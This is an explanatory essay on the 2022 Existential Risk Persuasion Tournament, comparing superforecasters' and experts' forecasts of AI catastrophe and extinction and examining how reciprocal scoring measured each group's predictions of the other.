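# How superforecasters and AI experts predicted each other's risk forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

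## The 2022 tournament and the gap between the two groups

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity's survival. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022. It recruited superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions (mostly about geopolitics and economics), and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and climate change. The two groups argued for four months and ended far apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers also asked participants to predict each other's answers and rewarded accurate predictions, so the tournament also recorded how well each group understood the other.

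Ezra Karger, an economist and one of the institute's research directors, described how the project began in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments had identified the superforecasters, applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, with a widely cited table of his personal estimates, including a one-in-ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over roughly the next century. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic attempt to ask a large group of specialists and proven forecasters the same questions in the same words.

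### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts. (Some of the institute's forum posts swap the two figures, including one that it wrote with Rose Hadshar. The same post counts 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so the swap must be a slip.)

To find experts, the institute wrote to organisations working on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. They chose 80 experts: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks in general, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. The AI group was the largest because AI had the most questions. The experts ranged from well-published researchers at leading AI labs to graduate students in synthetic biology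 and generalists at think tanks.

### Four stages

The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone had to answer the ones about catastrophe and extinction. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, about topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could choose to answer more.

In the first stage, each person forecast alone. Participants then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the two groups debated and revised their forecasts again. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and arguments and had a last chance to update. The private forecasts from the first stage provide a baseline for measuring any later persuasion.

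Participants did all of this in writing on an online platform. They had to explain their numbers at every stage, and Karger put the resulting text at more than five million words. Clancy, an outside economist who used the forecasts in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

The institute set aside money for accuracy bonuses, payable in 2024 and 2030, on questions that would be resolved by then. It also gave cash prizes to people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful, so participants had a financial reason to argue well. A bonus for accuracy about 2100 would have come too late to motivate anyone. For the distant dates, the organisers asked for each person's own belief without paying for accuracy, and instead rewarded good predictions of other people's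 answers, a method known as reciprocal scoring.

### What the forecasts were about

Karger recalled that earlier writing on "AI risk" used the phrase for anything from people finding AI annoying to AI killing everyone. The team spent about six months writing definitions to rule that out. Two of them matter here:

- An *AI catastrophe* means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period.
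- *AI extinction* means that AI causes human extinction or reduces the world's population below 5,000.

Both definitions count deaths, so a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs to AI systems would meet neither, although many writers on the subject would call it an existential catastrophe. The forecasts below therefore cover a narrower range of outcomes than some of the estimates that people compare them with, including Ord's.

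The Forecasting Research Institute summarised each group by its median, the answer with half the group above it and half below. Using the median instead of the mean makes a large difference when probabilities are very small. Suppose five forecasters answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 1% and 30%. Their mean is 6.3%, which is far from every individual answer and comes almost entirely from the last one. Their median is 0.4%, and it would stay there if the last forecaster said 5% or 90%. There is also some evidence that medians are more accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the median forecast beat individual forecasters by about one standard deviation on the questions that had resolved by then. Those were short-run questions, so the result applies to forecasts about 2100 only by analogy. A median also hides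 the spread within each group, including any minority who were very worried.

The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports for AI, with the gap between the groups worked out in two ways.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI catastrophe** | | | |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
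| Difference in percentage points | 0.34 | 4.27 | 9.87 |
| **AI extinction** | | | |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |
| Difference in percentage points | 0.02 | 1.07 | 2.62 |

### Two ways to measure the gap

From 2030 to 2100, the ratio between the two groups' extinction forecasts falls from 200 to about 8, which makes them appear to agree more about the distant future, but the difference in percentage points grows more than a hundredfold. For 2100, the gap is larger for extinction when measured as a ratio and larger for catastrophe when measured in percentage points.

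Which measure is the right one depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who is deciding how much to spend on prevention multiplies a probability by what is at stake, and for that purpose the percentage points count. A difference of 2.62 points in the chance of extinction is enormous when the stake is everyone alive. Someone who wants to know how much evidence it would take to bring the groups together should look at something close to the ratio. By Bayes' rule,

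$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{AI extinction happens})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{it does not})}.$$

The median superforecaster put the probability of AI extinction at 0.38%, or odds of about 1 to 262, and the median expert put it at 3%, or about 1 to 32. To move from the first forecast to the second, a forecaster would need evidence roughly eight times as likely in a world headed for AI extinction as in one that is not. That is a fairly modest amount of evidence, which makes it more striking that participants did not find it in four months of argument.

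The ratios for 2030 are less reliable because they rest on probabilities so small that people may not be able to tell them apart. In a separate survey by the institute, several hundred members of the public gave a median probability of 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The researchers then showed the same people a list of rare events with their true probabilities, and the median dropped to one in 30 million. Part of the drop may be anchoring, because when the team removed the lowest figures from the list, several respondents picked the lowest one that remained. Karger said in 2024 that nobody had yet tried this on the experts or the superforecasters. They are presumably more used to probabilities than the public is, but such a list could still change their forecasts, even if by much less than the 600,000-fold drop in the public's median.

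The choice of measure also affects how unusual AI looks beside the other risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points and closest on nuclear war. For extinction, however, the ratios between their forecasts are nearly the same. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5% and superforecasters at about 0.07%, a factor of seven, compared with a factor of eight for AI. The groups agreed by both measures only on natural causes such as asteroid impacts, with both near 0.004%. Karger took this as a sign that experts do not just give higher numbers for everything, and that the groups can agree where the historical record provides a base rate.

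The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. People sometimes mistakenly cite these figures as the forecasts for AI alone, and Karger misspoke in this way at one point in the interview.

A gap this large can change a practical conclusion. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts on engineered pathogens to ask whether faster science is good for the world. By his estimate, the experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. In one version of his model, speeding up science is inadvisable under the experts' forecasts if the long-run future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare, but that threshold is vastly higher under the superforecasters' forecasts.

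In surveys before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Despite the gap in their forecasts, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and that of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. Hadshar suggests they may have seen work on AI risk as underfunded compared with work on other risks.

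### How little the forecasts moved

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that "few minds were changed", and this was true even of the most active participants. In their journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views.

The best evidence for some convergence comes from the question about human extinction from AI by 2100. In their private first-stage forecasts, the AI experts had a median of 6% and the superforecasters 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. But the ratio between the medians fell only from 12 to about 8, which closes about a sixth of the gap on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same. Nearly all the movement in percentage points came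 from the experts, though the superforecasters also lowered their median slightly.

Even this small change may not be the result of persuasion. It is statistically significant (p below 0.05), but the test assumes that the forecasts are independent, and the participants had spent months reading each other's arguments. Karger also said the experts may have been reacting to the news of the time, such as growing attention to AI safety, and he put little weight on the result. The organisers cannot say whether views converged on the shorter-run questions because too few people gave both an early and a late forecast, which Karger called a flaw of the project.

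### Whom the experts represent

The institute sought out experts on existential risk, and people who think a danger is small seldom make a career of studying it. This recruitment does not support reading the table's 12% as the view of AI researchers in general and its 2% as the view of good forecasters. About 42% of the experts, against 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which AI risk has long been a leading concern. In the same survey, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk. These shares cover the experts in all fields, and going to a meetup is a weak sign of what someone believes, but a random sample of people who build or study AI systems would be very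 unlikely to look like this.

That probably raises the experts' estimates relative to those of the AI field as a whole, by an unknown amount. Karger called the group a "convenience sample" and said it might also be biased the other way, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend four months forecasting them. He was somewhat reassured that the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier expert surveys. That reassurance is limited, since worried people may also have been the most likely to answer those surveys.

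Both groups were partly self-selected. A commenter on the institute's announcement cited dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters, and guessed that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Three superforecasters whom Karger tried to recruit told him that they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and that they would not enjoy forecasting them, so the superforecasters who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

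## How predictions of other people's forecasts were scored

Forecasting contests normally rely on quick feedback about who was right. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe the standard method for finding superforecasters: start with thousands of people, ask them 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the most accurate 2%. No such method works for human extinction by 2100, because the question could take decades to resolve and forecasters could not be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

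Three months before the tournament opened, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed pairing each question about the distant future with a second one, which asks what other skilled forecasters will say. The second question is called an *intersubjective question*, and a person's *intersubjective accuracy* is how close their prediction comes to the forecasts the others gave. Organisers can measure this accuracy as soon as all the answers are in, without waiting for the events themselves, and reciprocal scoring rewards people for it. The three researchers called it a "silver standard", a stand-in for the gold standard of real outcomes.

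They also expected the quick feedback to make people forecast better. In Tetlock's earlier tournaments, accuracy fell fastest among specialists who reasoned from one big theory and made five-year forecasts in their own field. He blamed the long wait for results, which let them make bold forecasts without facing consequences. People who expect a score within days should be more careful. The proposal includes curves in which accuracy fades more slowly under reciprocal scoring, but these are guesses. The researchers said nobody yet knew how fast the link between the two kinds of accuracy would weaken over longer horizons.

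### Why honest effort should pay

People who earn money by agreeing with each other may agree on anything. John Maynard Keynes illustrated this in 1936 with a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. Shrewd entrants ignore their own taste and try to guess everyone else's.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, starts from the same worry. In its example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three answer 0, nobody can gain by being the only one to change, so the lazy answer is stable. The same holds for 100 million and 500 million. The organiser does not know the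 right answer and cannot tell whether the three agreed on a lazy answer or a careful one.

To rule out the lazy outcomes, the researchers assume that Anna always does the work. Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, even if they don't know who, and the prize is large enough to be worth the effort. Everyone also expects that hard work would lead the others to the same answer (a "common prior"). Under these assumptions, Bob and Charlie can win the prize only if they give the number that Anna's work will produce, and they can find that number by doing the same work. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues more briefly that if all the teams expect the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes the Schelling point, the answer that people choose without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

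The 2021 paper also has a more realistic model, without the all-or-nothing prize. Let $\theta$ be the true answer. A forecaster who spends effort $e$ gets a private estimate $\theta_i$, which is right on average and has variance $1/e$, so more work gives a better estimate. The forecaster then submits a number $f$ and receives

$$U = -\alpha (f-\theta)^2 - \pi (f-\bar f)^2 - C(e).$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average of everyone's forecasts, $\alpha$ is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, $\pi$ is the size of the prize for being close to the others, and $C(e)$ is the cost of the effort. The best number to submit is a weighted average of the forecaster's expectation of the truth and expectation of the crowd:

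$$f = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\pi}\,E[\theta\mid\theta_i] + \frac{\pi}{\alpha+\pi}\,E[\bar f\mid\theta_i].$$

If everyone's estimates scatter evenly around the truth, both expectations equal $\theta_i$. The forecaster then loses nothing by being honest, and a larger prize encourages more effort.

Honest reporting depends on that even scatter. Suppose a forecaster thinks the others' forecasts are too high by $b$ on average. Then $E[\bar f\mid\theta_i]$ is $\theta_i + b$, and the best submission is $\theta_i + \frac{\pi}{\alpha+\pi}b$. A forecaster who cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth moves three-quarters of the way towards an answer he or she believes is wrong. If all the forecasters share an error without knowing it, they report honestly, agree closely and still collect the prize.

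Karger and colleagues list four ways the method can fail: suspected bias, private information, laziness and collusion. To address bias, they suggest recruiting people with strong track records whom nobody has reason to suspect of bias. To address private information, they suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so someone on the other side who has read the article may as well use it. To discourage laziness and collusion, they suggest making everyone contribute visibly to team discussions and keeping team membership anonymous.

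The 2022 proposal is more direct about bias, stating that "the unknowability of priors is critical." Forecasters who can guess the other side's answer from its reputation can skip the research. The appendix gives the example of someone who has to predict the forecasts of China hawks, decides that they are obsessed with biological war, and bases the prediction on that alone.

### Tests on questions with known outcomes

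In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people through the survey platform Prolific. They dropped those who failed attention checks, rushed, or gave logically impossible forecasts, which left 1,284. Each person answered ten questions about what would happen by 30 June, less than four weeks ahead, on topics such as Covid cases in New York, the oil price, the stock market and the temperature in Sydney. For each question, they gave a best guess (the value they thought had a 50% chance of being too high) and four other percentiles to show their uncertainty.

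The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups and offered each group five bonuses of $100. In one group, the bonuses went to the people whose answers were closest to the real outcomes, and in another, to those closest to a superforecaster panel's forecasts. The third group, a control, received its bonuses by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions under the outcome-based rule. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better.

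| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error over all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus by lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Bonus for closeness to outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Bonus for closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On best guesses, people scored on matching superforecasters did as well as those scored on matching outcomes (p = 0.40) and better than the lottery control group (p = 0.001). Over all five percentiles, they did slightly worse than the outcome group (p = 0.03), with about two-thirds of its advantage over the control group. Comparing means instead of medians also gives about two-thirds for best guesses, though that difference from the outcome group could be due to chance. Scoring people against superforecasters therefore seems to keep most of the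 benefit of scoring them against outcomes, at least on questions like these.

It is unclear how far this carries over to AI risk. The instructions told the reciprocal group that superforecasters are very accurate and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Participants did not have to work out the game theory themselves and may have just followed this advice. The researchers also supplied a link to historical data for each question. Anyone who looked up last week's oil price already had a number close to both the true answer and the superforecasters' forecasts, but there is no comparable data series for AI extinction.

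The same paper reports an exercise from August 2020 in which two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters, with no contact between the teams, estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under 13 different policies. Each person's bonus depended on the squared distance between their estimates and the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies by lives saved in 2020 in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83). In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average. The most common reason respondents gave was that their own team's median was a good proxy for the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four said they had suspected the other team of bias. The researchers had picked this group to rule out such second-guessing, but a fair amount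 still occurred, although the distortions were small.

### What the tournament asked

The XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Hadshar reports that each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and of the experts. Participants got a higher reciprocal score if their predictions were closer to the two groups' actual forecasts.

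Hadshar does not give the exact wording of the prediction questions, the scoring formula or the size of the prizes. Hadshar also leaves unclear whether people had seen the other group's forecasts when they made their predictions. A superforecaster who predicted the experts' median in the private first stage could rely only on the experts' reputation and published arguments. After weeks on a merged team, the same person could answer partly from memory, so a large error would be a much worse sign of how well the groups understood each other.

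In the earlier experiments, a single number served as both a participant's prediction of the other forecasters and the forecast that the researchers used. The XPT asked for these separately, which changes what the score means. In terms of the model, the prize $\pi$ applied only to the predictions of others, and a participant's own forecast depended on $\alpha$, the wish to get it right. The advantage is that a superforecaster who thought the experts were far too worried could say so in one answer and predict their high number in another, with no reason to distort either. But the prize no longer directly rewarded participants for making careful forecasts of their own. It improved those forecasts only to the extent that working out what others believed also improved a participant's own view.

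Using experts as a target is a bigger departure. The method's inventors wanted people to predict forecasters with a record of accuracy and no known leaning. The XPT's organisers chose the experts for their knowledge of a field, and anybody who followed the subject knew that people who work on AI risk tend to be worried about it. A participant could therefore predict the experts' forecasts well without considering whether they were right. The assumption of a common prior also looks doubtful. The two groups' medians still differed by a factor of eight after four months of argument, so nobody had much reason to expect that hard work would bring both groups to the same answer.

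A good score on the experts' forecasts therefore mostly shows that someone understands how experts think, which is still worth measuring in a study of why two groups disagree. The 2021 paper mentions a similar idea from Scoblic and colleagues, who identified four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be good at predicting each school's forecasts. The hard part is turning the schools' verbal arguments into probabilities, since their general positions are well known.

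### An invented example

Suppose the organisers measured each error as the distance between the guess and the true median on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{error} = \left|\log_{10}\frac{\text{guess}}{\text{true median}}\right|.$$

An error of 0 means the prediction was perfect, and an error of 1 means it was ten times too high or too low. The actual median forecasts for AI-caused extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The three people in the table and the use of this formula are invented.

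| | Guess for superforecasters | Guess for AI experts | Log errors | Total log error | Total error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.4% | 2% | 0.02 and 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| Omar | 3% | 10% | 0.90 and 0.52 | 1.42 | 9.62 |
| Lena | 0.01% | 3% | 1.58 and 0 | 1.58 | 0.37 |

Ruth understands both groups well. Omar knows that the experts are more worried than the superforecasters, but his prediction for the superforecasters matches the experts' actual forecast, and his prediction for the experts is more than three times too high. Lena gets the experts exactly right, but her prediction for the superforecasters is 38 times too low. She comes last on the log scale but first in percentage points, because a guess about a very small number can't miss by many points unless it is far too high.

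The missing formula matters because squared distances, which the researchers used in the Covid exercise, suit death tolls but would reward Lena here. In the 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues recommended a logarithmic rule for scoring forecasts of rare events against real outcomes. The usual alternative, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so it barely separates small probabilities. If AI does not cause extinction by 2100, forecasts of 0.38% and 3% will earn Brier scores less than 0.002 apart on a scale from 0 to 2. We can't tell from that recommendation which rule the organisers applied to predictions of other people's forecasts.

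### Does the method reward truth or consensus?

A critic can accept all of the above and still object that reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing the consensus. A participant who found a sound argument that the risk is 20%, and wrongly assumed that the others would find it too, would score far worse than Ruth. Someone who realised that the others had missed the argument would score better by ignoring it when predicting their forecasts. Karger and colleagues themselves cite a result by Waggoner and Chen, who analysed a game in which two people earn more the closer their answers are. In equilibrium, the game elicits the players' common knowledge but not what only one of them has noticed.

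Karger and colleagues, who defend the method, conceded in 2022 that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth", since it may reflect shared misconceptions. But they argued that it matters whose consensus people have to predict. If a panel has often been right, its view is evidence about the world, and people trying to predict that view have a reason to look for the same evidence the panel would. For forecasts about 2100, the realistic alternative is to offer no reward for accuracy, and in the 2021 experiment the people who got their bonuses by lottery did worst. Karger and colleagues also proposed trusting intersubjective scores only where these prove useful, for instance by predicting real outcomes.

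This seems like a good reason to use the method, but there is little evidence that it identifies good forecasters of the distant future. Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the known signs of forecasting skill into five types and rank intersubjective measures second, behind past accuracy. However, the measures they examine compare a person's ordinary forecasts with the crowd's. They leave out methods that ask people to predict what others will say, as the XPT did. The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked some of the tournament's questions against real outcomes, but those questions were all short-run, so they can't show whether the method works for the distant future.

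Skilled forecasters can agree and still be wrong, as they were in the Covid exercise. In August 2020 the panel's median forecast was about 280,000 American deaths for that year, and the true figure was just under 379,000. Other projections at the time were similar, so reciprocal scoring probably didn't cause the error. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000 deaths, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. About 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year. A forecaster who predicted the real toll would almost certainly have earned a smaller bonus than one who predicted 110,000.

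## What the predictions revealed about each group

Superforecasters predicted other participants' forecasts more accurately than the experts did. Hadshar reports that this advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well.

### Who misjudged whom

Experts were worse than superforecasters at predicting superforecasters' forecasts, which is unsurprising, since they were guessing another group's views. Superforecasters faced the same difficulty in predicting experts' forecasts, but they did about as well as the experts themselves.

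The way the organisers grouped the experts may partly explain why they had no advantage in predicting their own group. On AI questions, participants had to predict the forecasts of AI experts, but most of the 80 experts worked in other fields. A specialist in nuclear weapons, for example, had no special insight into what AI experts would say. Hadshar gives no separate scores for the AI experts, who may have known their colleagues' views better. The experts' forecasts were probably also harder to predict, because the median of about 30 people depends more on who happens to take part than the median of 88.

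Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants could not see the forecasts of the group they were predicting. Participants could still pick up hints, because from the third stage on they shared a team with members of the other group.

Scores of this kind measure how far a guess was from the actual median, but not whether it was too high or too low. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Guesses of 30% and 0.3% for the AI experts' median would both be wrong by a factor of ten. To learn which way each group erred, we would need its median guess for the other group. Hadshar's account of the AI results does not include those guesses, and they can't be calculated from the scores.

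Karger and colleagues report in the abstract of their 2025 journal article that "strong AI-risk proponents" overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. The proponents' own forecasts were unusually extreme over the long range but not over the short range. Karger and colleagues don't give the size of the overestimates in the abstract.

Strong proponents are defined by their views, whereas the tournament's two groups were defined by background, so this finding does not show that the experts overestimated the superforecasters' forecasts. An AI expert who put the risk at 0.1% would presumably not count as a strong proponent, while a superforecaster who put it at 20% presumably would. There is evidence that the most worried participants overestimated how worried others were, but the abstract mentions no opposite error among the sceptics.

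However, that second error would be easy to miss if the researchers measured errors in percentage points, because even guesses that are far too low produce only small errors on that measure.

### What the best predictors forecast

Hadshar compares the 20% of each group with the highest reciprocal scores to the whole group, using the medians of people's own forecasts.

| | Superforecasters, top fifth (16) | All superforecasters (88) | AI experts, top fifth (5) | All AI experts (29 or 30) |
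|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI catastrophe** | | | | |
| By 2030 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.35% |
| By 2050 | 0.46% | 0.73% | 0.5% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 1.82% | 2.13% | 3% | 12% |
| **AI extinction** | | | | |
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.02% |
| By 2050 | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.08% | 1.1% |
| By 2100 | 0.088% | 0.38% | 0.24% | 3% |

(A fifth of 88 is nearer 18 than 16, so a few people presumably had no score.)

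In eleven of the twelve comparisons, the best predictors gave a lower median forecast than their group as a whole, and in the other the medians were equal. For extinction by 2100, the median among the best superforecaster predictors was about a quarter of their group's, and the median among the five best expert predictors was about a twelfth of theirs. The median for those five experts was even lower than the median for all superforecasters.

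People who understood the other group better did not always agree with it more. For extinction by 2100, the ratio between the groups' forecasts was about 8 in the full groups and under 3 among the best predictors. For extinction by 2050, it was 37 in the full groups and 40 among the best predictors.

The pattern also appears in forecasts of extinction from all causes, where the groups are larger. Clancy reproduces a chart of these forecasts from the tournament's working paper, Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting others' forecasts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. So the superforecasters who were worst at predicting others gave a slightly higher estimate than the median expert (6%), and the experts who were best at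 it roughly matched the median superforecaster (1%).

The AI comparison is much weaker because it depends on five people. Their median of 0.24% tells us that at least three of them gave 0.24% or less. Suppose that $k$ of the 29 AI experts gave a forecast that low, and that skill at predicting others had nothing to do with risk estimates. The top five would then be a random draw from the 29, and the chance of getting at least three low forecasters would be

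$$P = \sum_{j=3}^{5} \frac{\binom{k}{j}\binom{29-k}{5-j}}{\binom{29}{5}}.$$

If only three of the 29 were that low ($k = 3$), the chance is about 0.3%, and the result would be hard to dismiss as luck. The chance rises to 4.6% with six and 16% with nine. We can't determine from the published medians which of these values of $k$ is closest.

We can also learn little about AI experts outside the tournament from five people. If we treat them as a random sample of experts who are good at predicting others, the range from their lowest answer to their highest would contain the median of all such experts only 94% of the time. The same five people also produced all six rows of the table, and someone who thinks AI extinction is very unlikely by 2100 must think it at least as unlikely by 2030, so the rows are not six separate confirmations.

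The broader link between predicting others well and forecasting low risk is better supported, since it holds in both groups and for all-cause extinction. It could arise because good predictors have better judgement, because projecting one's own views onto others happens to work better for people with low estimates, or because superforecasters know each other well.

### Familiarity among superforecasters

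Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Karger mentioned recruiting them partly through a forum where they decide together what to work on next. They got more practice in the tournament's second stage, when they worked in teams made up only of superforecasters.

Familiarity with their own group seems like the best explanation of why superforecasters outscored experts overall. If it explains their scores, superforecasters should be good at predicting each other but have no particular advantage in predicting anyone else, and Hadshar reports this pattern.

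This explanation accounts less well for the pattern inside each group. The experts were mostly outside the superforecasters' circle, yet those with the best scores also gave the lowest estimates. Perhaps some of them spent time among forecasters, learned their views and came to share them, but Hadshar doesn't say who the five were. The best-connected superforecasters might know their group's opinion and share it, which would put them close to the group's median of 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100, but the top sixteen were at 0.088%.

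The institute could test this by rescoring everyone only on how well they predicted the experts' forecasts, where superforecasters' knowledge of one another would not help them. If the best predictors still gave low risk estimates, familiarity could not be the main reason.

### Better judgement

People who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give low risk estimates. Clancy, who had to choose between the two groups' forecasts for his study of faster science, takes this as a reason to trust the superforecasters, because people who can predict what others will say plausibly understand the opposing arguments best. This and two other arguments led him to put the chance that the superforecasters are right at about three in four.

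If he is right about why the good predictors scored well, superforecasters should have been better at predicting the experts, whose arguments they were supposed to have understood and rejected. They were only about as good as the experts. This removes much of the reason for crediting superforecasters as a group with a better understanding of the other side, though it doesn't rule out better judgement among the good predictors within each group.

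Good judgement should also show up in forecasts of real events. Hadshar says there is some evidence that people who score well on reciprocal questions also make accurate short-range forecasts. But when the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-run questions against outcomes, it found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. These results are consistent, because two things that each correlate with a third need not correlate with each other. But they don't show that people who are good at forecasting real events tend to give low estimates of the risk, which is the evidence Clancy's argument most needs.

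A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that two strong forecasters outside the tournament, the forecasting group Samotsvety and the prediction platform Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. Both had stood out in a contest run by the blogger Scott Alexander. Hadshar lists a Metaculus forecast of 1.9% for AI extinction by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and was chosen partly because it drew the attention of someone who was also more worried than the superforecasters.

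Clancy also argues that participants who worry about AI seem to worry about everything. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural event, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The least concerned third gave 0.01%. Views about AI should have almost no bearing on estimates of asteroid risk, so Clancy infers that one side has a general bias, and he thinks it is more likely to be the pessimists. People who are too pessimistic about catastrophes may be drawn to study them for a living, whereas forecasters who are too optimistic should do badly in tournaments and learn from it.

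The second half of that argument is weaker than it looks. Karger pointed out that most of what researchers know about forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. If a forecaster habitually says 0.01% when the right answer is 1%, we would expect one surprise in a hundred such questions, and ordinary tournaments ask few of them. A superforecaster could be far too optimistic about rare disasters for years without getting the feedback Clancy has in mind.

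Clancy's remaining argument is about track records, though he calls the evidence scant. In a 2023 survey by Rhys, academics and superforecasters did about equally well at predicting the effects of development programmes two to nine years later, but the superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the answer. Clancy also cites a 2014 report in which Gary Ackerman asked futurists and biosecurity experts how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The low ends of their estimates add up to 1.23 expected attacks, the midpoints to 2.75 and the high ends to 5.4. There was apparently one attack. That fits the low estimates best, but if attacks happen independently, there would still be about a 24% chance of one or none when 2.75 are expected. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against the experts' highest estimates than against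 their middle ones.

### Projection

People often estimate what others think by starting from their own opinion and adjusting too little. This would explain why strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, without assuming any difference in people's judgement about AI itself.

To see what projection would do to the scores, let $x$ be a person's own forecast, $m$ the true median of the group they are predicting, and $g$ their guess. Suppose the guess lies part of the way from the truth to their own view on a logarithmic scale:

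$$\log g = (1-w)\log m + w\log x.$$

People don't project at all when $w=0$, and they assume everyone agrees with them when $w=1$. The log error is $w\,|\log x - \log m|$, so it grows as a person's own view moves away from the group's in either direction. The table applies this to three invented participants who project halfway ($w = 0.5$) when predicting the two groups' median forecasts for AI-caused extinction by 2100.

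| Own forecast | Guess for superforecasters (true median 0.38%) | Guess for AI experts (true median 3%) | Total log error | Total error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.088% | 0.18% | 0.51% | 1.08 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 0.62% | 1.7% | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 2.8% | 7.7% | 1.27 | 7.1 |

The person at 20% does worst on both measures, and by a wide margin in percentage points. Projection therefore fits the bottom of the accuracy ranking well, since the least accurate experts put the chance of extinction from all causes at 32%.

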